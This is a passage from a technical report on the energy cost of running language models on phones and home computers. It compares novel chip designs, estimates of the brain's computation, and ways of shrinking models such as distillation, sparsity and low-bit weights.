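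A replaceable part would solve some of this. Li proposes a cartridge that fits the M.2 slot most PCs already have for storage drives. A slow link would be enough, because only 832 kB would cross it for each token. Li projects a cost of $165 for a 7-billion-weight cartridge at volumes above 100,000, using an older and cheaper 28 nm process. The cartridge would need eight chips totaling 3,680 square millimeters, or more than twice that area if the wiring is less compact than Li hopes.

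Cartridges might also let companies sell closed models for home use, since copying weights out of a circuit is harder than copying a file. Li estimates that extraction would cost over $50,000 rather than $2,000. That would stop most individuals, but a competitor would pay it for a frontier model.

No such cartridge is on sale. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator, and Taalas offers it through a chatbot and an online service. The chip's custom 3-bit and 6-bit weights make the model somewhat worse than the same model on a graphics chip. Bajic says the HC2 will fix this by using standard 4-bit numbers.

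The chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its data center graphics chips (AMD, 2026), but three days after the purchase, LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how. The announced plan does not include phones or laptops.

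### Computing inside the memory

Doing the arithmetic inside the memory greatly shortens the distance the weights travel, and the weights can still be changed. The processor sends the memory a list of numbers representing the text so far. Small circuits beside the memory cells multiply those numbers by the stored weights and send back only the sums. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds 16.8 million numbers, but only 4,096 numbers go in and 4,096 come out, so about 2,000 times fewer numbers cross the link between processor and memory.

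Li describes two such products. UPMEM builds small processors into DRAM, and Samsung has added arithmetic units to high-bandwidth memory. Samsung's version does 1.2 trillion operations per second at 6.4 W, or 5.3 pJ per operation. Using a 16-bit weight takes two operations, or about 11 pJ. Fetching the same weight from phone memory, at 3.7 pJ per bit, takes 59 pJ before any arithmetic.

This would be more than a fivefold saving if the 6.4 W includes reading the memory cells, which Li does not specify. If it doesn't, the saving could be smaller, because arithmetic beside the cells still requires reading them, which probably uses most of the energy in stacked memory.

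Heat limits how much arithmetic designers can put in DRAM. Li gives a ceiling of 5 to 10 W per square centimeter to protect the memory cells. This is a serious constraint in a server, but a phone can shed only about 4 W in total, so it would rarely reach the ceiling.

### Analog and optical arithmetic

Analog chips can do the multiplication in the memory cells. In a common design, each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance, meaning how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage proportional to the input, and the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance, which represents the input times the weight. The currents from cells that share a wire add together, and a converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a digital number.

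Mamaluy and colleagues point to an analog design that stores each weight on a capacitor with two transistors and replaces the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication with a few movements of charge. They estimate that the device alone would use 1 to 100 femtojoules (fJ) per operation, compared with 100 to 5,000 fJ for digital logic. The design would need transistors that respond very linearly and hold their charge well, but today's transistors are optimized for switching fully on and off.

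The converters offset part of the energy saving. Suppose a converter uses 1 pJ to read one 8-bit result. If 256 cells share it, conversion adds only 4 fJ per multiplication, but if 16 cells share it, conversion adds 62 fJ. Larger arrays reduce the conversion energy per multiplication further, but their totals cover a wider range and need more precise converters. Each extra bit of precision in an analog circuit takes about four times the energy, because it requires halving the random noise, which averages out slowly. Cells also vary from one to the next, and some types drift after programming, so a chip may need recalibration.

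IBM researchers reported one of the largest measured examples in Nature in 2023. Their chip stored weights in 35 million cells of phase-change memory, a material whose resistance depends on how it has been heated, and reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is about 0.08 pJ per operation, about a ninth of the H100's 0.7 pJ, though the two chips work at different precisions. Five of the chips together held a speech recognition model with 45 million weights, which was nearly as accurate as the same model in software. At 9 million weights per chip, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 900 chips. Analog memory targets the right part of the energy per token, but it would have to become hundreds of times denser to fit a useful language model in a phone.

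Optical chips do the same multiplication with light. The chip encodes each input in the strength of a beam, dims the beam in proportion to the weight, and adds several beams at a detector. Light loses little energy as it crosses the chip, but converting electrical signals to light and back takes energy.

The company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor in Nature in 2025 that did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 W of electricity. That is 1.2 pJ per operation, more than an H100 uses at its peak. An optical multiplier also still gets its weights from electronic memory, which is a bigger problem for local AI. Even a perfect multiplier would save a single user no more than the 7% of energy shown in the table.

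### Logic that recovers its energy

The laws of physics don't require a chip to turn all of its switching energy into heat. When a chip connects a gate abruptly to its supply, charge rushes across a large voltage difference and half of the energy delivered becomes heat, with the other half following when the gate discharges. Adiabatic logic raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the gate's voltage keeps up with it and the difference between them stays small. The heat from one change is approximately:

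E = (RC ÷ t) × C × V²

R is the resistance of the path, C is the gate's capacitance, V is the final voltage, and t is the time the ramp takes. A conventional gate loses half of C × V², while a ramp lasting 50 times RC loses 1/25 as much. Afterward the supply lowers its voltage just as gradually and the charge flows back. A resonant circuit can store the returned energy for the next cycle.

The logic also has to be reversible. A gate that erased information would release at least the Landauer minimum as heat, and in practice the abrupt change would waste much more. The chip therefore keeps its intermediate results until it can undo the steps that produced them, which takes extra gates.

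Slower ramps waste less energy but give the transistors more time to leak. Switching losses are proportional to 1/t, where t is the ramp time, and leakage losses are proportional to t, so the total is lowest when the two are equal. In preliminary modeling, Frank and Edwards found that adiabatic logic could be up to nearly 400 times as efficient as conventional logic, but only at very low power per square centimeter of chip.

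Running an adiabatic gate twice as fast doubles the heat from each change and therefore quadruples the power, whereas a conventional gate's power doubles. The adiabatic advantage is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the power density. Frank and Edwards calculated a 21-fold advantage at 0.18 W per square centimeter for 2022 transistors at their standard voltage. Extending this rule gives an advantage of about 4.5-fold for a phone chip that spreads 4 W over one square centimeter, and none for an H100, which runs at about 86 W per square centimeter. Adiabatic logic would therefore suit cool, slow devices better than data center chips, unless chipmakers spread the work over many more transistors.

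There is little hardware evidence. Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank worked, sent a small test chip for manufacture in 2020. In simulations with a simplified load, its resonant power supply lost only about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, but the researchers still needed a working prototype.

Adiabatic logic would save a current phone at most the same 7%. It would be more useful in a fixed-weight chip, where arithmetic accounts for nearly three quarters of the remaining energy when the context is short. Frank and Edwards modeled logic gates and the wires between them, not memory.

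### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic computers use the thermal noise that conventional chips spend extra energy to overcome. One kind consists of p-bits, circuits that flicker randomly between 0 and 1. Signals from neighboring p-bits make a 1 more or less likely. The user sets the strength of each connection, lets the network settle, and reads the p-bits repeatedly. Configurations that fit the connections well appear often, so the readings are samples from a probability distribution the user programmed.

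Language and image models also sample from probability distributions, which is why companies hope to run them on thermodynamic chips. However, in a language model, only the last step, choosing a token, is random. To save much energy, a thermodynamic chip also has to replace the matrix multiplications that calculate the distribution.

Extropic has the largest company effort. Its *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates the first silicon prototype, X0, to early 2025 and the desktop research system, XTR-0, to the third quarter of 2025. The company's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the design of a much larger chip, Z1, was ready for manufacture. Z1 has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and should take more than 50 million samples per second on less than 1 W. Extropic plans to give early customers access in 2027, so its efficiency figures for Z1 are predictions.

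Universities have built p-bit machines too. Northwestern University (2025) described a chip that uses voltage-controlled magnetism to produce the randomness, and its researchers estimated the performance of larger versions from simulated designs. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a larger machine. Earlier p-bit machines were limited by the capacity and memory bandwidth of a single chip.

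#### Energy, time and accuracy

Two theoretical results from 2026 help to explain what these machines could achieve. In Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, a computation has two stages. The operator first pushes the device from its starting distribution to one that encodes the answer, then samples it for long enough to read the answer accurately. The bound is:

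energy lost × total time × (1 − Q) ≥ constant × D²

D measures how far apart the starting and final distributions are, and Q is the share of the total time spent sampling. Raising Q from 80% to 90% cuts the variance of the random error by about 11%, but it halves the time left for the push and so doubles the minimum energy. Near the limit, small gains in accuracy require much more energy unless the computation takes longer.

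Reaching the bound exactly requires knowing the final distribution, and therefore the answer, in advance. Rolandi and colleagues also designed near-optimal methods that don't need this and demonstrated them on matrix inversion, again only in theory.

Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated a network of 74 noisy units that recognizes handwritten digits. With a single run per image, it classified 97.25% of test images correctly, about as well as a simple neural network and slightly below the 97.70% it reached with the noise removed. Each run begins by switching on about 61,000 trained values. Doing this gradually cut the entropy produced, a measure of wasted energy, more than tenfold without reducing accuracy. At the most efficient setting, the computer came within about 40% of the thermodynamic limit but took more than twice as long as with an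 abrupt start.

Whitelam could also make the computer faster by strengthening all the connections and adding noise to match. This produced no more entropy, but it gave off more heat. The model includes only the energy of the noisy units and the work done on them. A physical version would also need circuits to set 61,000 connections and load each image, and these could easily use more energy than the units do.

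#### Claims of thousandfold savings

De (2026), in *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning*, estimates a ten-million-fold energy saving for image generation. De tested the method by solving equations for a small network trained on handwritten digits, without any thermodynamic hardware. The design keeps a digital part that does 0.032% as much computation as the original network. If that part ran with the efficiency of an ordinary chip, the total saving could not exceed about 3,000-fold, even if the rest used no energy.

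De also says that Extropic achieved a 10,000-fold gain on fabricated hardware. Extropic says only that a chip like Z1 could achieve this gain on suitable tasks.

Extropic's most relevant claim for language models is its estimate, in *Z1T* (2026), that a family of models resembling transformers would use over 100 times less energy on Z1 than on graphics chips. Transformers are the design behind nearly all current language models. The estimate assumes that programmable digital chips do the operations Z1 can't. The models are unusually sparse, with only four inputs to each output in the Z1 version, so they are not existing language models moved to new hardware.

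As a rough estimate, if Z1 uses 1 W and every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, one update takes about 0.07 pJ. Z1T recovers ordinary numbers by averaging many readings, and getting 4 bits of precision from one p-bit takes about 64 readings, or 4.7 pJ. Spread over 16 connections, that is 0.3 pJ per multiplication, about a fifth of what an H100 uses for a 16-bit multiply-and-add. Z1 may use much less than 1 W, but most of a hundredfold saving would probably have to come from sparse connections and from not fetching weights.

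Z1 can avoid fetching weights from memory only if the whole model fits on the chip. With 16 connections per p-bit, each shared by two p-bits, it has at most 2.2 million connections, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights. Extropic's planned stick for small devices holds two Z1 chips. A model of Llama's size would have to be loaded onto them in thousands of pieces for every token, so the device would still have to read the weights from memory.

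## What the brain shows about the energy reasoning needs

The human brain runs on about 20 W, roughly the heat a fanless laptop can shed and about five times what a phone can sustain. People do mathematics and write software with that much power, so human-level reasoning at 20 W is physically possible.

It is hard to say whether a silicon chip could reason on as little energy as the brain. The brain stores memory where it computes, sends slow electrical and chemical signals, and runs algorithms that nobody has written down. Comparing the two starts with an estimate of how much computation the brain does.

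### Counting the brain's operations

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that drew on more than 30 experts. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one, and by the arithmetic that reproduces the spike's effect:

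10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

In the simplest model, each spike takes one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough, and allows up to 100 operations per spike in case synapses do something more complicated. Working out when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the same range as for synapses.

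The brain's energy supply helps us estimate how often its neurons fire on average. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that even 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average, which is far too high by Lennie's calculation.

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), includes a check based on vision. A program that recognizes images about ten times a second, as people can, needs around 10^10 FLOP/s. If that is 1% of what the visual cortex does, and matching people fully would take 100 times more computation, scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15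 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the 1% and the 100 very made-up, so this result is only weak support for his 10^15 estimate.

These figures describe an amount that would be enough, and the minimum may be far lower. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a new one but not the fewest that would work. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use, which local devices lack.

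### From the brain to one gaming card

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives 75% odds that a single PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives 85% odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or better. Both forecasts assume people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient.

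Byrnes prefers the low end of Carlsmith's figures for both synapses and firing rate, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. If each spike through a synapse counts as one operation, the total is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with 8.3 × 10^13 for the RTX 4090.

He considers this generous, because simulating neurons one by one is a wasteful way to reproduce what they compute. A laptop multiplies two numbers in a few clock cycles, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take it far longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 MHz. Emulating it perfectly strained a 3 GHz PC, while good-enough emulators had run on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. He guesses that a similar shortcut would cut the brain's computation about 100-fold. He doesn't justify that number, and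 he keeps it as a safety margin.

His original memory estimate was about 10 GB. He reasoned that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge that language models hold, such as vocabulary and facts. He guessed that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could be compressed to 100 GB and still hold 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. A person's share would then take up about 1 GB in a tenth of the cortex, which implies about 10 GB for all of it. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB per second, so it could read the full 10 GB a hundred times a second.

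In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB because Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, reportedly memorized about 9,000 books almost word for word, which could take 3 GB or more even as compressed text. Byrnes also admitted that he had confused the information a brain ends up with and the capacity it needs to learn. A learner needs much more room than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many weak guesses until the evidence favors a few. He thinks this matters less than 1% of the time once the AI is running, and he left his odds unchanged.

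The first correction weakens the claim about a single card more than Byrnes acknowledges, because 100 GB is four times the RTX 4090's memory. A laptop with 128 GB, such as the largest M5 Max model, could hold 100 GB but could read all of it only about six times a second. Byrnes replies that most memories are dormant at any moment, which is why people often need a hint to recall something. Even so, reading 1,000 GB per second at the 3.7 to 11.3 pJ per bit used earlier takes 30 to 90 W, more than the whole brain uses.

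The brain also learns on 20 W. Over its first twenty years it uses about 3,500 kWh, less than a 600 W PC running nonstop uses in one year. At 10^14 FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in that time, over a thousand times fewer than a recent training run for a top model. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. Physics evidently allows training on a home machine too, but today's training methods are nowhere near that efficient.

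### Sparse signals and separate memory

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of AI hardware, replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that the brain's operations and a graphics chip's are not interchangeable. The brain is sparse, meaning most synapses are idle at any moment and each neuron connects to only a small share of the others. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, where it multiplies complete tables of numbers, zeros included. Cannell estimates that imitating the brain with dense arithmetic would mean updating 10^15 connections, most of them zeros, 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. That is a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

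Memory makes the problem worse. If each of 10^14 synapses stores about 5 bits, the brain holds roughly 60 TB. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a network that size would fill about 1,000 graphics chips. Moving all its weights 3 cm from memory to processor would take about 3,000 J per pass, or 300 kW at 100 passes per second. The same chips could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once and share each read of the weights among them, but one person at home doesn't need that many.

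Even with perfect sparsity, a chip with separate memory would use far more power than the brain. If it fetched only the weights of synapses that had just received a spike, it would fetch 10^14 weights per second. At 5 bits per weight and 3.7 pJ per bit, that would take about 1,900 W, roughly 90 times the brain's total power. The brain avoids this because its weights never move. It sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and by Cannell's count there is about one signal for every 10,000 weights.

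Byrnes answers that an AI has no reason to copy the brain's wiring. The part of the cortex that first processes images probably learns to detect edges separately for each small patch of the view, while an artificial network can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Cannell thinks a network that saves storage this way has to do more arithmetic for each thought. If so, the brain should need fewer operations per thought than a language model does. In Byrnes's rough comparison it needs more, with GPT-3 using about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for something like one thought and the brain's language areas about 3 × 10^12. By Cannell's own figures, the two are about equal.

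Neither calculation is precise enough to settle the question, but the success of small language models favors Byrnes's view on memory. EXAONE 4.0 32B, the open-weight model that scored 74% on graduate-level science questions, has about one weight for every 3,000 synapses in the brain. But such tests do not measure everything a brain can do, particularly learning a new job over months.

Knowing that an algorithm is possible also doesn't mean knowing how it works. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Byrnes's biggest doubt about his own view is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more computation.

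### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limit

Cannell also argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that is possible for hardware of its size that loses its signal energy as heat, as both the brain and today's chips do.

He estimates that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 J). That is 39 kT, below the 61 kT that an H100 would need to limit accidental errors to one a year. He then assumes that a signal loses this much energy in every nanometer of wire it crosses, or about 100 femtojoules (fJ) per millimeter. At the brain's low voltages, the loss could fall to 10 fJ per millimeter. Across all the brain's wiring, these losses add up to between 0.1 and 1 W.

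Synapses need a similar amount, another 0.1 to 1 W across the brain. They work with analog quantities, and random noise blurs a quantity made up of only a few charged particles, so multiplying with 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 of them. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at about 10 W, so there seems to be little room for it to be more efficient.

Several critics disputed the claim that these are limits of physics. DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, points out that a machine erasing a bit has to lose only the Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts, however reliably it held the bit before, and can in principle recover the rest of the energy. The minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is then under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 for the analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting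 through space carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

The wire calculation held up less well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest for the best technical arguments about Cannell's claims. Byrnes, one of the winners, objected to treating a wire as a chain of nanometer-long steps that copy a bit from one to the next. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire together, so no bit is copied from step to step. Another winner, spxtr, calculated that 100 meters of ordinary coaxial cable could carry data for about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimeter, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The organizer, who had given a talk presenting Cannell's view, became much more skeptical of it.

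But a coaxial cable is far too thick to fit on a chip. With the wire capacitance of present chips, sending a bit loses about 72 fJ per millimeter at 0.6 V and about 12 fJ at 0.245 V. Both figures are within Cannell's range, so although his explanation is probably wrong, his range is right for the wires that chipmakers can build.

If Cannell is right, conventional hardware could not run a brain-like mind on much less power than the brain uses. A phone limited to 4 W would have to run such a mind several times more slowly than a person thinks, or run a smaller one. Chips with separate memory would never come close to the brain's efficiency, so a laptop with human-level reasoning would need hardware that computes where it stores its weights. Cannell also expects AI to match people only when conventional chips have nearly stopped improving, which would leave little room for a sudden leap beyond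 human ability.

If Cannell is wrong about the physics, machines could eventually be far more efficient than brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist he was arguing against, estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. But most of that improvement would require hardware such as reversible logic or superconducting wires, which won't be in a laptop in the next decade. Local AI depends much more on whether a mind needs a weight for every synapse, as Cannell separately claims. If good reasoning fits in tens of gigabytes instead of tens of terabytes, a home machine can run it even if Cannell is right about the physics.

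### Operations per joule

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, based on 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s at 20 W. For AI chips it uses 10^12 FLOP/J, about a quarter of the FP16 peak of Nvidia's B200, to allow for data movement and cooling. By these figures the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as energy-efficient as the chips, which Sharma gives as roughly 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude.

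Most of that range comes from disagreement about the brain. The table shows what each estimate implies:

| Estimate of the brain's computation | FLOP/J at 20 W | Power on a chip at 10^12 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 5 × 10^12 | 100 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 5 × 10^13 | 1,000 W |
| 10^16 FLOP/s (Sharma's central value) | 5 × 10^14 | 10,000 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range) | 5 × 10^15 | 100,000 W |

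On Byrnes's estimate, the brain is only five times as efficient as a working chip and about level with the peak efficiency of the best chips of late 2026. The higher estimates can be compared with the limits on conventional logic. If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, the cautious limit from Frank and Edwards's figures is about 3 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 8-bit precision, and Ho and colleagues' ceiling is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J. On 20 W, conventional logic could do about 6 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s by the cautious figures, so 10^15 is within reach except at the low end. It could do 10^16 only by the optimistic ceiling, and could not do 10^17 by either. These figures leave out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory.

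Comparing energy per finished task avoids having to count the brain's operations. Someone who spends ten minutes writing a 500-token answer uses about 12,000 J in the brain alone. A phone running a model at 0.5 J per token uses 250 J to write an answer of the same length, and Ostrovsky's estimate for a chatbot's reply from a data center is 2,160 J. The phone's answer may well be worse. But where a small model can do the job, the phone already uses less energy than a person, and it could write 24,000 tokens of reasoning before it used as much as the brain.

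## How much capability fits in a small model

In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test on which random guessing scores about 25%. Less than two years later, a model with 8 billion weights scored 61%. Epoch AI, which collected both scores, lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, over 200 times as many. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model takes up less than 5 GB.

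Developers closed that gap mostly by training small models on the output of large ones and on far more text. They can also cut the energy per token by using only some of a model's weights at a time, or by storing each weight in fewer bits.

### Distillation and longer training

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". In the original form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the word the writer chose. In a simpler form, the teacher writes solutions to many problems and the student trains on that text. Some AI companies forbid others to use their models' answers this way.

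DeepSeek used the simpler form in January 2025, when it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on the output of its own much larger reasoning model, R1. The training didn't change Qwen's size, so its scores before and after can be compared directly. By Epoch AI's figures, its score rose from 47% to 62% on GPQA Diamond, and from 70% to 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten choices per question. Part of the gain comes from longer answers, because the model also learned to reason step by step before answering. In May 2025 DeepSeek did the same with an 8-billion-weight model, the one that scored 61%, which roughly matched the 32-billion-weight model.

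Longer training makes small models better without a teacher. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens of text per weight, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling laws. But a model is trained only once, while extra weights add computation to every token it writes, so it makes sense to train a smaller model on more text than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the training text per active weight has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models get 20 times the Chinchilla amount, or roughly 400 tokens per weight.

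Small models take relatively little computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than 1% of Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5. But a distilled model also depends on the training of its teacher, so counting only its own training understates the total.

### Using a few weights at a time

In April 2025 Alibaba released two models of nearly equal total size, one of them a mixture-of-experts model, which makes the trade-off easy to see:

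| Model | Weights used per token | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Memory energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 66.8% | 79.8% | 0.47 J |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3 billion | 62% | 78% | 0.04 J |

The energy figures assume 4-bit weights and 3.7 pJ per bit, and exclude the context. The sparse model scored about five points lower on one test and two points lower on the other, but used less than a tenth of the memory energy. An updated version scored 71% on GPQA Diamond in July, so three months of training improvements more than made up for the loss.

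Sparse models still need room for all their weights. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes how the company ran a 748-billion-weight model at 79 tokens per second on a machine with one 24 GB gaming card. Reading all 510 GB of weights for each token at that speed would have required 40 TB/s of bandwidth, over 20 times what an RTX 5090 has. But most of the weights sat in 468 GiB of main memory attached to a server processor, hardware few people have at home.

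### Fewer bits per weight

Most local models store weights in about 4 bits, and some now use about 2. Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy four models with 3 to 14 billion weights lose when stored in fewer bits, averaging over eight tests. Their method kept over 99.5% of the 16-bit accuracy at 6 and 8 bits, 95% at 3.5 bits and 69% at 2 bits, so accuracy falls quickly below about 3.5 bits.

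Going from 4 bits to 2 also saves less than half the memory energy, because the output layer and the context stay the same size. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 2-bit version would read about 25 billion bits per token instead of 38.9 billion, which would cut memory energy per token from 0.144 J to about 0.09 J, or 36%. On a gaming card, the 2-bit version ran 36% faster than the 4-bit one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found larger losses at ordinary precisions. Across eight models, going from 16 bits to 8 lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and going from 8 to 4 lowered it by about the same amount again. Qwen3 14B fell from 54.5% to 49% on graduate-level questions while its energy use fell 3.2-fold. The two studies conflict most at 8 bits, where Lee and colleagues found almost no loss. The studies used different models and tests, and the quality of the conversion to lower precision varies,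 so a careful 4-bit version probably loses less than 5.5 points.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that a larger model at 4 bits beats a smaller one at 16 bits. In their example, Qwen3 14B at 4 bits scored 49.0% and Qwen3 4B at 16 bits scored 48.5%. But these models take up 7 GB and 8 GB, so the example mostly shows that two models of about the same size in memory do about equally well.

The lowest precision in practical use is ternary, where each weight is −1, 0 or +1, which takes 1.58 bits in theory. Bonsai 2 27B, a ternary version of a strong Alibaba model released in August 2026, takes up 7.2 GB, or 2.1 bits per weight with overhead. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, found that it wrote 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version on the same card, but got only 12 of 47 cases right on a test of sorting requests, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. Every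 extra mistake was in the same field of the answer. The test is small, but errors that consistent are unlikely to be chance.

A model can combine sparsity and low precision. Nvidia designed Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74 billion weights, to fit in 24 GB along with 128,000 tokens of context. Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, ran it at about 90 tokens per second on a card from 2020, with 2.3 GB of memory left over. The weights must therefore average less than about 2.5 bits each. The card can read its whole memory only about 40 times a second, so to reach that speed the model must also skip most of its weights or predict several tokens ahead.

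### The Intelligence per Watt study

Saad-Falcon and colleagues wanted to know how much ordinary AI use small models could take over from data centers. They ran more than 20 local models on 8 kinds of hardware, including Apple's M4 Max and Nvidia's B200, and gave them about a million questions. Half came from real ChatGPT conversations and nearly half from a collection of reasoning problems. The rest came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 subjects. Each question was a single request with a single reply. The measure they proposed is:

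intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw

The study came out in November 2025. A 2026 revision has the same main results and adds tests of phones, low-precision weights and agents.

#### What 88.7% means

The best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. Many of the exam questions have ten answer choices, and if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Real models do far better than chance, but a home user has to choose one answer without knowing which model is right. The study acknowledges this selection effect when explaining why the local models together beat the three best closed models on some tests.

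The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3%. It uses fewer than 20 billion weights per token, but with weights stored at 4 bits each it needs a machine with around 128 GB of memory. The table compares it with two smaller models and with the best score by a closed model in the study.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 50.2% | 77.3% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
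| Reasoning problems | 57.9% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 82.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 51.8% | 48.9% | 55.3% | 66.5% |

On chats, gpt-oss-120b, the largest local model, nearly ties with the best closed model, but the scoring is loose. Chats have no single right answer, so Qwen3-235B judged each reply against one of its own, and a win or a tie counted as a success. By this standard GPT-5 fails 18% of ordinary chats, which suggests the score partly reflects the judge's preferences. On the other three tests, which have reference answers, gpt-oss-120b trails the best closed model by 9 to 18 points.

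#### Models and chips

Between 2023 and 2025, intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold. The study attributes 3.1-fold to better models and 1.7-fold to better chips:

| Year | Model | Chip | Questions answered | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
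| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The last column is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt, which gives power. The models' share of the gain is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the chips' share is the fall in power.

Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. A chip that draws half the power and takes twice as long scores twice as well, although it uses the same energy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, its accuracy per watt was about 7 times that of the M4 Max, but its accuracy per joule was only twice as high, because it took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. Accuracy per joule is the better guide to battery life. By that measure the total gain was 18-fold, with 3.1-fold from models and 5.9-fold from chips, whereas models contributed more than chips to the gain in accuracy per watt.

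The study also compared local chips with data center chips running the same models one question at a time. The B200 was 1.4 times as good per watt as the M4 Max (1.5 times in the study's 2025 version) and 1.6 to 2.3 times as good per joule. A SambaNova chip was 6.5 to 7.4 times as good per joule. With 64 questions in a batch, the B200's advantage over the Mac for Qwen3 8B grows to about 28-fold.

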